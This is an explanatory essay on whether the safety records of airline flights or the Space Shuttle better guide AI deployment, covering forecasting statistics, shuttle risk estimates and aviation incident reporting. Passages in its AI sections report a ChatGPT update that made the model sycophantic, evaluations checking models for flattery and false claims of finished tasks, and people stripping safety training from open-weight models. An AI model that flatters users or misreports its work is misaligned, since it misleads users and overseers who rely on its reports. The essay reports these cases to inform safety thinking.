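# Commercial Aviation or the Space Shuttle: Which Safety Record Is the Better Guide to AI Deployment?

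## What is being compared

People who argue about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the history of flight. They disagree about whether releasing an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is more like dispatching an airline flight or launching a Space Shuttle. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Crews and engineers report small errors before these grow into accidents, and manufacturers and regulators have repaired one weakness after another until fatal crashes became rare. NASA flew the Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both seven-person crews died, and each disaster followed a run of successes that had made the danger look smaller than it was.

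The computer scientist Yann LeCun favours the airline comparison, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses similar reasoning, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superhuman AI, prefer a comparison closer to the shuttle, the space probe, which nobody can reach to repair after launch. If AI is like the airlines, a developer should release models, watch them closely and fix what goes wrong. The shuttle comparison implies that a clean record is weak evidence of safety and that most of the safety work has to come before launch.

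### One case, many reference classes

Both sides are forecasting from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. But any case belongs to many such sets. Someone who boards a small charter plane in Alaska in January is an air passenger, a passenger in a light aircraft, a winter traveller and a customer of one particular pilot. Each group has its own accident rate, and she can't determine from the rates alone which one applies to her.

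Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) says it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that versions of it affect competing accounts of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, although many philosophers think it is a problem only for those who define probability as the frequency of an event in a series of cases. So a forecaster still faces the problem if she calls her estimate of AI risk a judgement instead of a statistic.

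Planners of large construction projects face this problem. Some use reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on how comparable projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this an "outside view", in contrast to the "inside view" of a conventional forecast, which looks at the project at hand. The resulting corrections can be large. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), reports that a rail planner must add 40% to the first estimate to have an even chance of keeping to budget, and 68% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 10%.

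The method depends on choosing a suitable class. Narrowing the class removes cases that differ too much from the new one, but can leave too few to calculate with. Cantarelli and colleagues cover a study of 52 projects in which matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left. For fusion power plants the narrow class is empty, since nobody has built one, and some forecasters propose using other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky gave rise to the method, writes in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view gives a roughly accurate forecast if the forecaster has chosen the class properly. He calls the striking accuracy of one such forecast, about a project of his own, a fluke.

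Advanced AI is in much the same position as fusion. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected the reference classes that people have used for catastrophe from superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such AI has no real precedent. Comparisons therefore need care, but they are still worth making, because planners tend to insist that their project is unique even when it resembles many others. A comparison can also be useful without a close match. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that much of their value did not depend on similarity. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI, and why. The same should hold for aircraft and spacecraft, if one compares them with AI feature by feature.

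### How a model reaches its users

An AI model of this kind consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers that are identical in every copy of one version. The developer sets them by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the numbers using a huge collection of text and other data. In post-training, the developer turns the result into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes both stages for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the steps of post-training. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

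Developers then test the model. OpenAI runs automated question sets in subjects such as mathematics and coding, checks how the model handles malicious requests and questions about suicide or health, and has experienced staff talk with it at length. For its most capable models, it also has people inside and outside the company attack the model to find faults, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task.

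Developers then often use a staged rollout, giving a new version to a few users first and extending it to others if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who try a new Claude model on their own work in the days before its public release. OpenAI gives a candidate version to a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at how they rate it, which answers they prefer and how they use it.

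Developers continue to monitor a model after launch. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too eager to please. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. It monitored the new version over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An airline could not refit its fleet that quickly, but aircraft manufacturers also take far longer than two days to put a new design into service everywhere.

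Such changes are frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch. Companies release successive systems, watch how people use them and correct the next version based on what they see, a cycle they call iterative deployment.

### Hosted models and published weights

A rollback works only if the developer still controls the copies. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a partner, and users reach the model over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the host can monitor and investigate abuse, limit request rates, block users, improve the safeguards, or retire the model. The developer and its partners sometimes share this control. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model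 fail once it is retired. But some partner platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates.

A developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Such models matter because they are not far behind the leading closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer loses all of the host's powers over it. The new owner can retrain it, strip out its safety training, connect it to other software and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

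OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the company could not add protections or revoke access after publishing these two open-weight models. Before release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as an attacker might. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did nearly as well without such retraining, and OpenAI concluded that publication would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This testing resembles preparation for a shuttle launch more than airline maintenance, because the developer has to look for faults while it can still withhold the model.

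*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes options between closed and fully open release. Developers can restrict a model to researchers or approved users, or open it gradually so that they and defenders can watch the uptake at each step. After full publication, the remaining controls lie mainly with the websites that distribute models and the businesses that run them. Openness makes a faulty model much harder to recall, but it also has a safety benefit. Outsiders can examine the weights, which makes failures easier to study and may reveal faults that the developer missed.

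### Six questions

Six features separate the airlines' record from the shuttle's, and one can ask about each of them for an AI model.

1. How many trials are there? A trial is one occasion on which the system could fail. A long series of trials pins down a failure rate that a short series leaves wide open.
2. What does one failure cost? People can learn from their errors only if the errors leave them able to try again.
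3. How alike are the trials? A thousand easy flights are weak evidence about a hard one.
4. Does anyone notice the failures? A system that fails quietly builds up a clean record that it does not deserve.
5. Can anyone repair the fault, and soon enough to spare the next user?
6. Do trials fail independently? If one shared fault can bring down many of them together, the number of trials overstates how much the record has tested.

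| | Airline flights | Shuttle launches | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Tens of millions a year | 135 in thirty years | open |
| Cost of one failure | Up to several hundred lives; most other aircraft keep flying | Seven lives, one of a handful of spacecraft, and over two years without a launch | open |
| Likeness of trials | High: the same aircraft types, routes and procedures | Moderate: one basic design, but changing missions, weather and wear | open |
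| Failures noticed | Crashes always; many smaller errors through recorders and reports | Crashes always; engineers saw the warning damage, but managers accepted it | open |
| Repair | Across a whole fleet, often while it stays in service | Between flights, and hardly at all during one | open |
| Independence | Mostly, except where aircraft share a design fault | Weak: every launch relied on the same design and the same organisation | open |

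The last column depends on evidence from deployed models. Even its first entry, though, has no answer until one has decided what to count.

### What counts as one trial

AI already has a far longer record than aviation when measured by number of uses. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At their present rate, airlines would need more than half a century to make that many flights. A conversation usually takes several messages, but the number of conversations still reaches the billions within weeks. Use has grown since then, and CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users across its products.

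The record is short when counted by version. Anthropic lists 38 versions of Claude, of which 25 are current or recently retired and 13 are older, while the shuttle flew more than three times that many missions.

Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without a catastrophe, and each trial had the same unknown probability p of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out every value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely leaves values up to about 3/n. For one day of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, that upper limit is roughly one in a billion per message. For 38 versions, it is about one in thirteen per version. A clean record would therefore be very reassuring about the next message but not at all about the next release.

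Aviation has the same ambiguity, because a trial could be a flight or a new design. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, but manufacturers introduce only a few wholly new airliner designs in a decade. If each design counts as one trial, the whole shuttle program was a single trial.

The right unit to count as a trial depends on where the fault lies. If an oddly worded question leads a model to tell one user the wrong dose of a drug, the natural unit is the conversation. For an agent, a model that works through a long job with software tools, it is the task. If training has put a fault into the weights, the version is the better unit, because every conversation with that version carries the same fault and a billion more conversations are not a billion tests of how well the developer trained it. If the developer publishes the weights, the unit is the publication, which happens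 once per version and cannot be undone.

The two counts also help explain why developers rely so heavily on monitoring models in use. Even if each of Anthropic's 4,100 simulated sessions had run to fifty messages, they would equal about seven seconds of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. A test of that size would very probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten million messages, but at ChatGPT's volume that fault would appear about 250 times a day.

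## What the accident statistics show

Airlines fly often enough that we can measure their safety by counting accidents. In 2025 they made 38.7 million flights and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), whose members account for about 85% of the world's air traffic. That is one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights. At that rate, a passenger who took one flight a day would go about 13,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

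A single year's count is still a rough guide, because it depends on a handful of events. From 2021 to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, a year as busy as 2025 would have about seven fatal accidents on average, and roughly two such years in five would have eight or more by chance. The eight in 2025 are not evidence that flying became more dangerous. Deaths vary far more than accidents do. They rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over three quarters of the 2025 total. The five-year rate is also based on only about 30 fatal accidents, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 4 million flights to one in 8 million.

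The rate has also fallen slowly. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and took about nine years to cut that rate by a little over a third, or roughly 5% a year. With seven accidents in a year, a 5% fall is a third of one accident, which is too small to detect by comparing one year with the next. Airlines can detect such progress only because they make tens of millions of flights a year and keep comparable figures for a decade or more.

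Counting milder accidents gives more data. Airlines had 1.32 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.42 the year before and a five-year average of 1.27. Structural damage counts as an accident if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents enter the count as repairs get more expensive. Safety has therefore improved by more than this series indicates.

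### The shuttle's record

The shuttle was lost twice in 135 flights, or about once in 68. With so few flights, the underlying risk is very uncertain. If it was the same on every flight, anything from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560 would fit the record reasonably well. Even at 1 in 560, a shuttle flight would be about 10,000 times as dangerous as an airline flight. The record is therefore precise enough to rank the two, but too imprecise for a manager who has to decide whether the next launch is safe enough.

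The Shuttle's risk also changed over its thirty years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates how, using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that calculates the chance of a disaster from the chances of smaller failures. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a cracked engine part or a debris strike. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail, and they use fault trees to trace each failure back to broken parts and human mistakes. They then assign a probability to every element and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in what NASA calls loss of crew and vehicle.

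*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a model of the shuttle's risk to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed. The model gave a typical flight at that time a 1 in 85 chance of loss, with a likely range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Damage in orbit from tiny meteoroids and space junk was the largest risk, at nearly a third of the total. Hamlin and colleagues note that the estimate fits the shuttle's record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. This match is weaker support than it sounds, because the team built the model after both accidents, using knowledge gained from them, and because two losses in 129 flights would fit many other rates too.

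For the retrospective study, Hamlin changed the current model to reflect the shuttle's design and procedures at a series of earlier milestones. The results put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and about 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, which ended with the loss of Challenger. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a Florida Today report for these figures. The paper Hamlin presented later that year put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). On the Florida Today figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in its first 25 flights, but it lost one.

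By the Shuttle's last flights, the risk had fallen to about 1 in 90. Hamlin found that it fell in steps, rather than in the smooth decline engineers often expect as a system gains experience. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers, and it dropped sharply only after the accidents had made those dangers obvious. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia by about 35%.

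Some changes to the shuttle program raised its risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, more debris hit the spacecraft. This raised the total risk by about 80%, beginning with STS-88, a 1998 flight. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), adds that the risk also rose when NASA disabled the ejection seats, when it gave up safety margin for better performance, and when an engine upgrade had unintended effects.

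None of this was visible in the count of successful flights. NASA flew the shuttle 87 times in a row without a loss between Challenger and Columbia. Anyone who relied on that count alone would have judged the shuttle safer after each landing, including the landings after the foam change.

### What people believed at the time

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked NASA staff how likely they had thought a disaster was. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he writes that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, he notes, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. If the retrospective study is right, the engineers underestimated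 the risk by a factor of about ten and the managers by about ten thousand.

Feynman found little support for the managers' number. NASA officials had argued that past failure rates for rockets did not apply because those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

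Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, estimated the risk from past flights. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, or about 1 in 25. Some of these failures were early problems with new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Because the shuttle had two boosters, its risk of a booster failure was double each of these figures.

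The following estimates include several that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected.

| When | Whose estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co. | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
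| Before Challenger | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | Judgement |
| Before Challenger | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Judgement |
| 1995 | NASA | 1 in 131 | PRA of part of the shuttle |
| 1998 | NASA | 1 in 234 | Similar PRA, never published |
| 2003 to 2010 | NASA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA, after Columbia |
| 2011, looking back | NASA | About 1 in 10 for the first 25 flights | Full PRA applied to earlier designs |

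Weatherwax's estimate was the most accurate of those made before Challenger, and it relied on failure data where the others relied on judgement. That fits the argument planners make for taking an "outside view" of construction projects, which means forecasting from the record of similar past projects. Detailed modelling did not guarantee a better estimate. NASA's most reassuring probabilistic risk assessment dates from 1998, the year the foam change nearly doubled the risk.

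Besides the flights themselves, the engineers could learn from failures that stopped short of disaster, as Feynman's analysis of the shuttle's main engines shows. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing faults. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The shuttle had three engines, but the crew could survive some engine failures. He concluded that the risk to the mission from unknown engine faults alone could not be put below 1 in 500, and that known but unsolved problems added to it.

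NASA's managers estimated the total chance of engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers who reported to them estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Such wide disagreement among people who had access to the same engines is itself a reason for caution.

### Why calculated risks come out too low

NASA would have missed most of the danger before Challenger even if it had carried out a careful probabilistic risk assessment. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated how much it would have missed in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They started from Hamlin's retrospective estimates, which include what NASA learned from both accidents. To remove that knowledge, they replaced the high early probabilities for the accidents' two causes, solid rocket failure and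 debris strikes, with the much lower ones that NASA had arrived at by the end of the programme. They treat the difference between the two results as the part of the risk that a good analyst at the time would have overlooked or underrated.

A perfect calculation from what was known in 1986 would have put the chance of losing Challenger on its last flight at about 1 in 50. The actual risk was about five times as high. By the shuttle program's 87th flight, the actual risk was still about three times what an analyst would have calculated in this way.

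Calling these dangers "unknown" is misleading, because engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the tank could damage the spacecraft. But NASA underestimated how likely these failures were. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence after earlier successes, along with poor validation. For example, nobody had adequately checked the model of foam damage to the wing's front edge across the full range of flight conditions.

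Other systems show similar gaps. For the early Soyuz family of Soviet rockets, the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk, and for the American Atlas rocket it was about three times. The American Delta rocket had almost no gap. Its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. In nuclear power, an influential 1975 American study predicted one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014, three had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000.

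Benjamin and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these cases. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, time pressure, and cost or schedule given as much priority as safety, the overlooked risk is likely to be about four times the calculated risk, making the total five times as high. Under extreme time pressure, it could be up to nine times. They would drop this allowance only after about 125 flights, and only with signs that the failure rate has levelled off. They base the rule mainly on spaceflight and fit it to only a few programmes, so the exact multiples are not very reliable. But the calculated risk was too low in nearly every case they examined, and several of the conditions they list, such as new technology and schedule pressure, also apply to AI companies.

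They also estimate that the total risk halved after about 40 flights of each rocket type, including the shuttle, because engineers removed each hidden danger once it was discovered. This smooth decline is hard to reconcile with Hamlin's finding that the shuttle's risk barely changed during its first 25 flights. Fitting a smooth curve to a few abrupt drops in risk can make learning look more automatic than it was. The rockets' engineers could also learn from more failures than the shuttle's could. Atlas had its first ten failures within 19 flights and the programme continued, but no crewed programme could have survived that rate of loss.

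### What a clean run can prove

Before Challenger NASA had 24 successful flights behind it, and one can calculate exactly how much comfort they justified. The limit of about 3/n that a clean run of n trials puts on the failure rate p comes from setting the chance of such a run equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

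p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n flights without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 depends on the choice of 5% as the cutoff, because at a failure rate of 3/n a clean run would occur about 5% of the time. Feynman gives a looser version, in which n perfect flights show only that the chance of failure is probably below 1/n. At a failure rate of 1/n, however, a clean run would still occur about 37% of the time.

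For 24 flights without a loss, the upper limit on the risk is about 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. The retrospective estimates of 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 are just below that limit. If they are right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was (8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵, or about 7%. If every flight had carried the 1 in 12 risk that Hamlin later gave for the first flight, the chance was about 12%. NASA was lucky, but its record was not improbable enough at these risks to justify confidence in the managers' number.

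By the same arithmetic, the run could do little to settle the dispute between managers and engineers. The 24 clean flights were 99.98% likely if the managers were right and 79% likely if the engineers were, so they favoured the managers by less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers by 1,000 to 1. But even with the loss included, the flights could not show whether the engineers were themselves too optimistic, because 24 successes followed by a loss were about as likely at a risk of 1 in 10 as at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

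The rule of three also gives the length of record that one needs before making a given claim:

| Claim | Failure-free record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle loss below 1 in 100 per flight | 300 flights | 67 years at the shuttle's average pace |
| Shuttle loss below 1 in 100,000 per flight | 300,000 flights | 67,000 years at the same pace |
| Fatal airline accident below 1 in 4.8 million per flight | 14.5 million flights | Four and a half months of world traffic |
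| AI catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per model release | 3,000 releases | 300 years at ten releases a year |

Airlines could, in principle, complete enough flights without a fatal accident to demonstrate their safety within months, but they almost never do, because at a rate of one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights they would expect three in that time. They know their rate because they have had accidents and counted them. Operators of a system that has never failed can only put an upper limit on its failure rate.

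A small risk per flight can still make an eventual loss very likely. NASA flew the shuttle 110 times after Challenger. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one more loss over those flights was 67%. If it was 1 in 50, the chance was 89%. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar who studied the shuttle in the early 1990s, thought another loss nearly certain. Pielke (2024) recalls in *Lost in Space* that he needed only "history and the binomial distribution" to reach that view.

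### Faults that no flight had triggered

A run of successes can also hide a fault because none of the flights met the conditions that would trigger it. Orr, who worked on the shuttle's software, lists errors in it that could have killed a crew and that flew before anyone discovered them. One, which dated from before the first flight, would have left the steering jets without fuel if engine failures had forced a crew to change from one kind of emergency abort to another during a particular 1.5-second window. Switching to the backup software would not have helped. Orr lists 24 of the first 25 flights as exposed to this error, but none of them had the emergency that would have triggered it. Testers at IBM, which wrote the software, found the error six weeks after the Challenger accident.

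In June 1984, the shuttle nearly flew with another error, which could have disrupted the timing of the commands that separate the boosters and the fuel tank from the spacecraft. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. The crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the backup. A launch abort six seconds before lift-off kept the shuttle on the ground. Engineers found and fixed the error before the mission flew in August, so it does not appear in the flight record.

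Testing the whole system more often would reveal some of these faults, but Benjamin and colleagues note that full tests in flight conditions are too expensive to run often enough to demonstrate a low probability of failure. Testing parts separately is cheaper but tends to miss accidents in which one part damages another, as happened with both Challenger and Columbia.

Software often has the same problem, even though a computer can run tests day and night, as two papers from 1993 explain. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls. A common target for such systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, proving this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is over 300,000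 years on one computer or over 300 years on a thousand.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if software has run for a certain time without failing, someone with no other grounds for confidence should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. By the same reasoning, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after the space shuttle's first 24 flights had all succeeded, have put the chance of another 24 successes at 51% and the chance of losing the shuttle on the next flight at 1 in 26.

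These two results mean that trust in software at this level has to come partly from understanding how the system works. Feynman makes the same point about hardware. He contrasts the way NASA built the shuttle's engine, putting it together all at once, with the usual way of building aircraft engines, in which engineers test the materials, then the parts, and finally the whole engine. By the end they understand most of the ways the engine can fail, so they don't have to infer its safety from a count of successful runs. AI developers can't yet do the equivalent for a large model, because they set its weights by training and only partly understand what the weights do.

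### When the trials differ or share a fault

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing and that the outcome of one trial does not affect or predict the outcome of another. Both assumptions can fail even for airlines. IATA's world average covers very different kinds of flying. From 2021 to 2025, jets from North Asian airlines had 0.14 accidents per million flights, while turboprops from African airlines had 14.4, about a hundred times as many. A long run of safe jet flights in China is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a turboprop in Congo. Shuttle flights also differed from one another. Challenger's last launch was in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, so none of the 24 previous successful flights had tested the booster seals at such a low temperature.

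Trials are not independent when they share a hidden weakness. If every airliner ran the same clock software, and the software would crash on a certain date, millions of safe flights before then would provide no information about the fault, and all the aircraft would have the problem at once. When trials are less strongly linked, statisticians use an effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information as the linked ones.

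Both objections apply to an AI model's safety record. All conversations with one version of a model use the same weights, but after each update, such as the five that OpenAI made to GPT-4o, the earlier conversations are only indirect evidence about the new version. The conditions of use also change, even when the model stays the same. A model that has safely answered a billion questions still has almost no record of running a company's computers for a week.

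## How airlines learn from small failures

Airlines make enough flights to measure their accident rate, but the number of flights did not make the rate low. A flight that narrowly misses a mountain and lands safely counts as a success in the accident statistics. The near miss makes later flights safer only if the crew reports it, other crews who could make the same mistake hear about it, and someone with the power to change the procedure does so.

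On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

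The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, agreed to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA designed it. The system opened on 15 April 1976. It collects accounts of hazards and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It uses confidential reporting, in which people report errors to a body that hides their identity and does not punish them.

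### The path of one report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a chart on the way into an airport and finds she is 300 feet too low. She corrects the error and lands normally. She can then report it to NASA online or on paper. The form has boxes for the weather, the aircraft and the phase of flight, a space to describe what happened, and a strip for her name and telephone number. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can report too. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. A little over half came from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers.

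The form goes to NASA rather than the FAA because the FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, and few people would volunteer their mistakes to an agency with that power. NASA does not enforce flying rules or investigate airline accidents. The FAA is not allowed to ask who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to reveal it.

*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes what happens next. Two specialists read the report within three days. If it points to a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. Analysts match the report with others about the same event, label it so researchers can find it, and remove names, companies and other identifying details. NASA posts the strip back to the pilot and keeps no record of who she is. The anonymous version may then go into a public database, where airlines, manufacturers, unions and researchers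 can read it.

The pilot should keep the strip, because it proves that she reported. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, it may still rule that she broke a regulation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days of making it or learning of it, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified. Under the form's instructions, people should not use it to report accidents or crimes.

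NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Of the 36 alerts it sent in February 2026, 13 were about airports and eight were about air traffic control equipment or procedures.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. In the early 2000s NASA received about 38,000 a year, less than a third of today's volume, but the increase does not mean that flying has become three times as dangerous. The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends, because many people never file one and NASA does not check most of those it gets. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought its value came from studying the accounts carefully rather than counting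 them.

NASA also cannot make anyone act on a report. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system does not demand corrections or even monitor whether they happen, because people might stop reporting if they thought NASA was taking sides. This independence encourages pilots to admit mistakes, but it leaves any corrections to other organisations, including the FAA.

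### Recorders, investigators and shared data

Pilots can report only what they notice, so airlines also use flight-data monitoring, in which analysts study recordings from ordinary flights as well as crashes. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, gives the example of landings. If aircraft increasingly approach a runway too fast or out of line with it, an analyst can see the pattern before one crashes, even if no crew thought its own approach worth reporting.

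An FAA programme combines such data across companies. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and had access to onboard recordings from over 32 million flights and radar data from over 120 million. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes the companies' identities before analysing their data. This extends NASA's bargain with individual pilots to whole airlines, which might otherwise keep embarrassing data to themselves.

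When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the crew. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, as the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) notes. It ends an investigation with recommendations, which the FAA may decline.

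In 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for risks in this material and agree on what to do about them. Its members decided early not to compete on safety, and Higgins points out that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. The team set out to cut the risk of death on US airline flights by 80% in ten years, and later reported an 83% reduction.

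That figure is weaker evidence for the team's methods than it looks. It compares two periods, and the team began work soon after some bad years. In 1996 alone, the crashes of ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 killed 340 people. Some improvement was likely after such a year, whatever the team did.

### How much of the improvement came from reporting?

NASA writes that the accidents its incident reporting system has prevented are "unknowable", but it can point to changes that the reports helped bring about. The reports contributed to crew resource management, a style of training developed around 1979 that teaches crews to share information and junior members to challenge a captain's mistakes. They also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, and to the early work on TCAS, the system that warns airliners of a possible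 collision.

Many other things improved over the same period. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes airline safety to technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce. Engines became more reliable, satellite navigation helped crews know where they were, and simulators let them practise emergencies. In the mid-1970s, as the reporting system was starting, the FAA began to require large airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. If crashes like that of Flight 514 became rarer afterwards, the device and the reports could both have contributed.

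Comparing countries would not show how much reporting has improved safety. Twelve other countries had copied the American reporting system by 2021, but their airlines also bought newer aircraft. Pilots' reports also helped to produce some of the equipment and training that made flying safer, so the effects of reporting cannot be fully separated from theirs. It is reasonable to believe that reporting has prevented accidents, because it has exposed hazards that people then removed, but not to estimate what percentage of the improvement it caused.

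### The 2025 collision at Washington

Warnings had been accumulating for years before an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with PSA Airlines Flight 5342 on 29 January 2025, as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, in the deadliest US aviation disaster since 2001.

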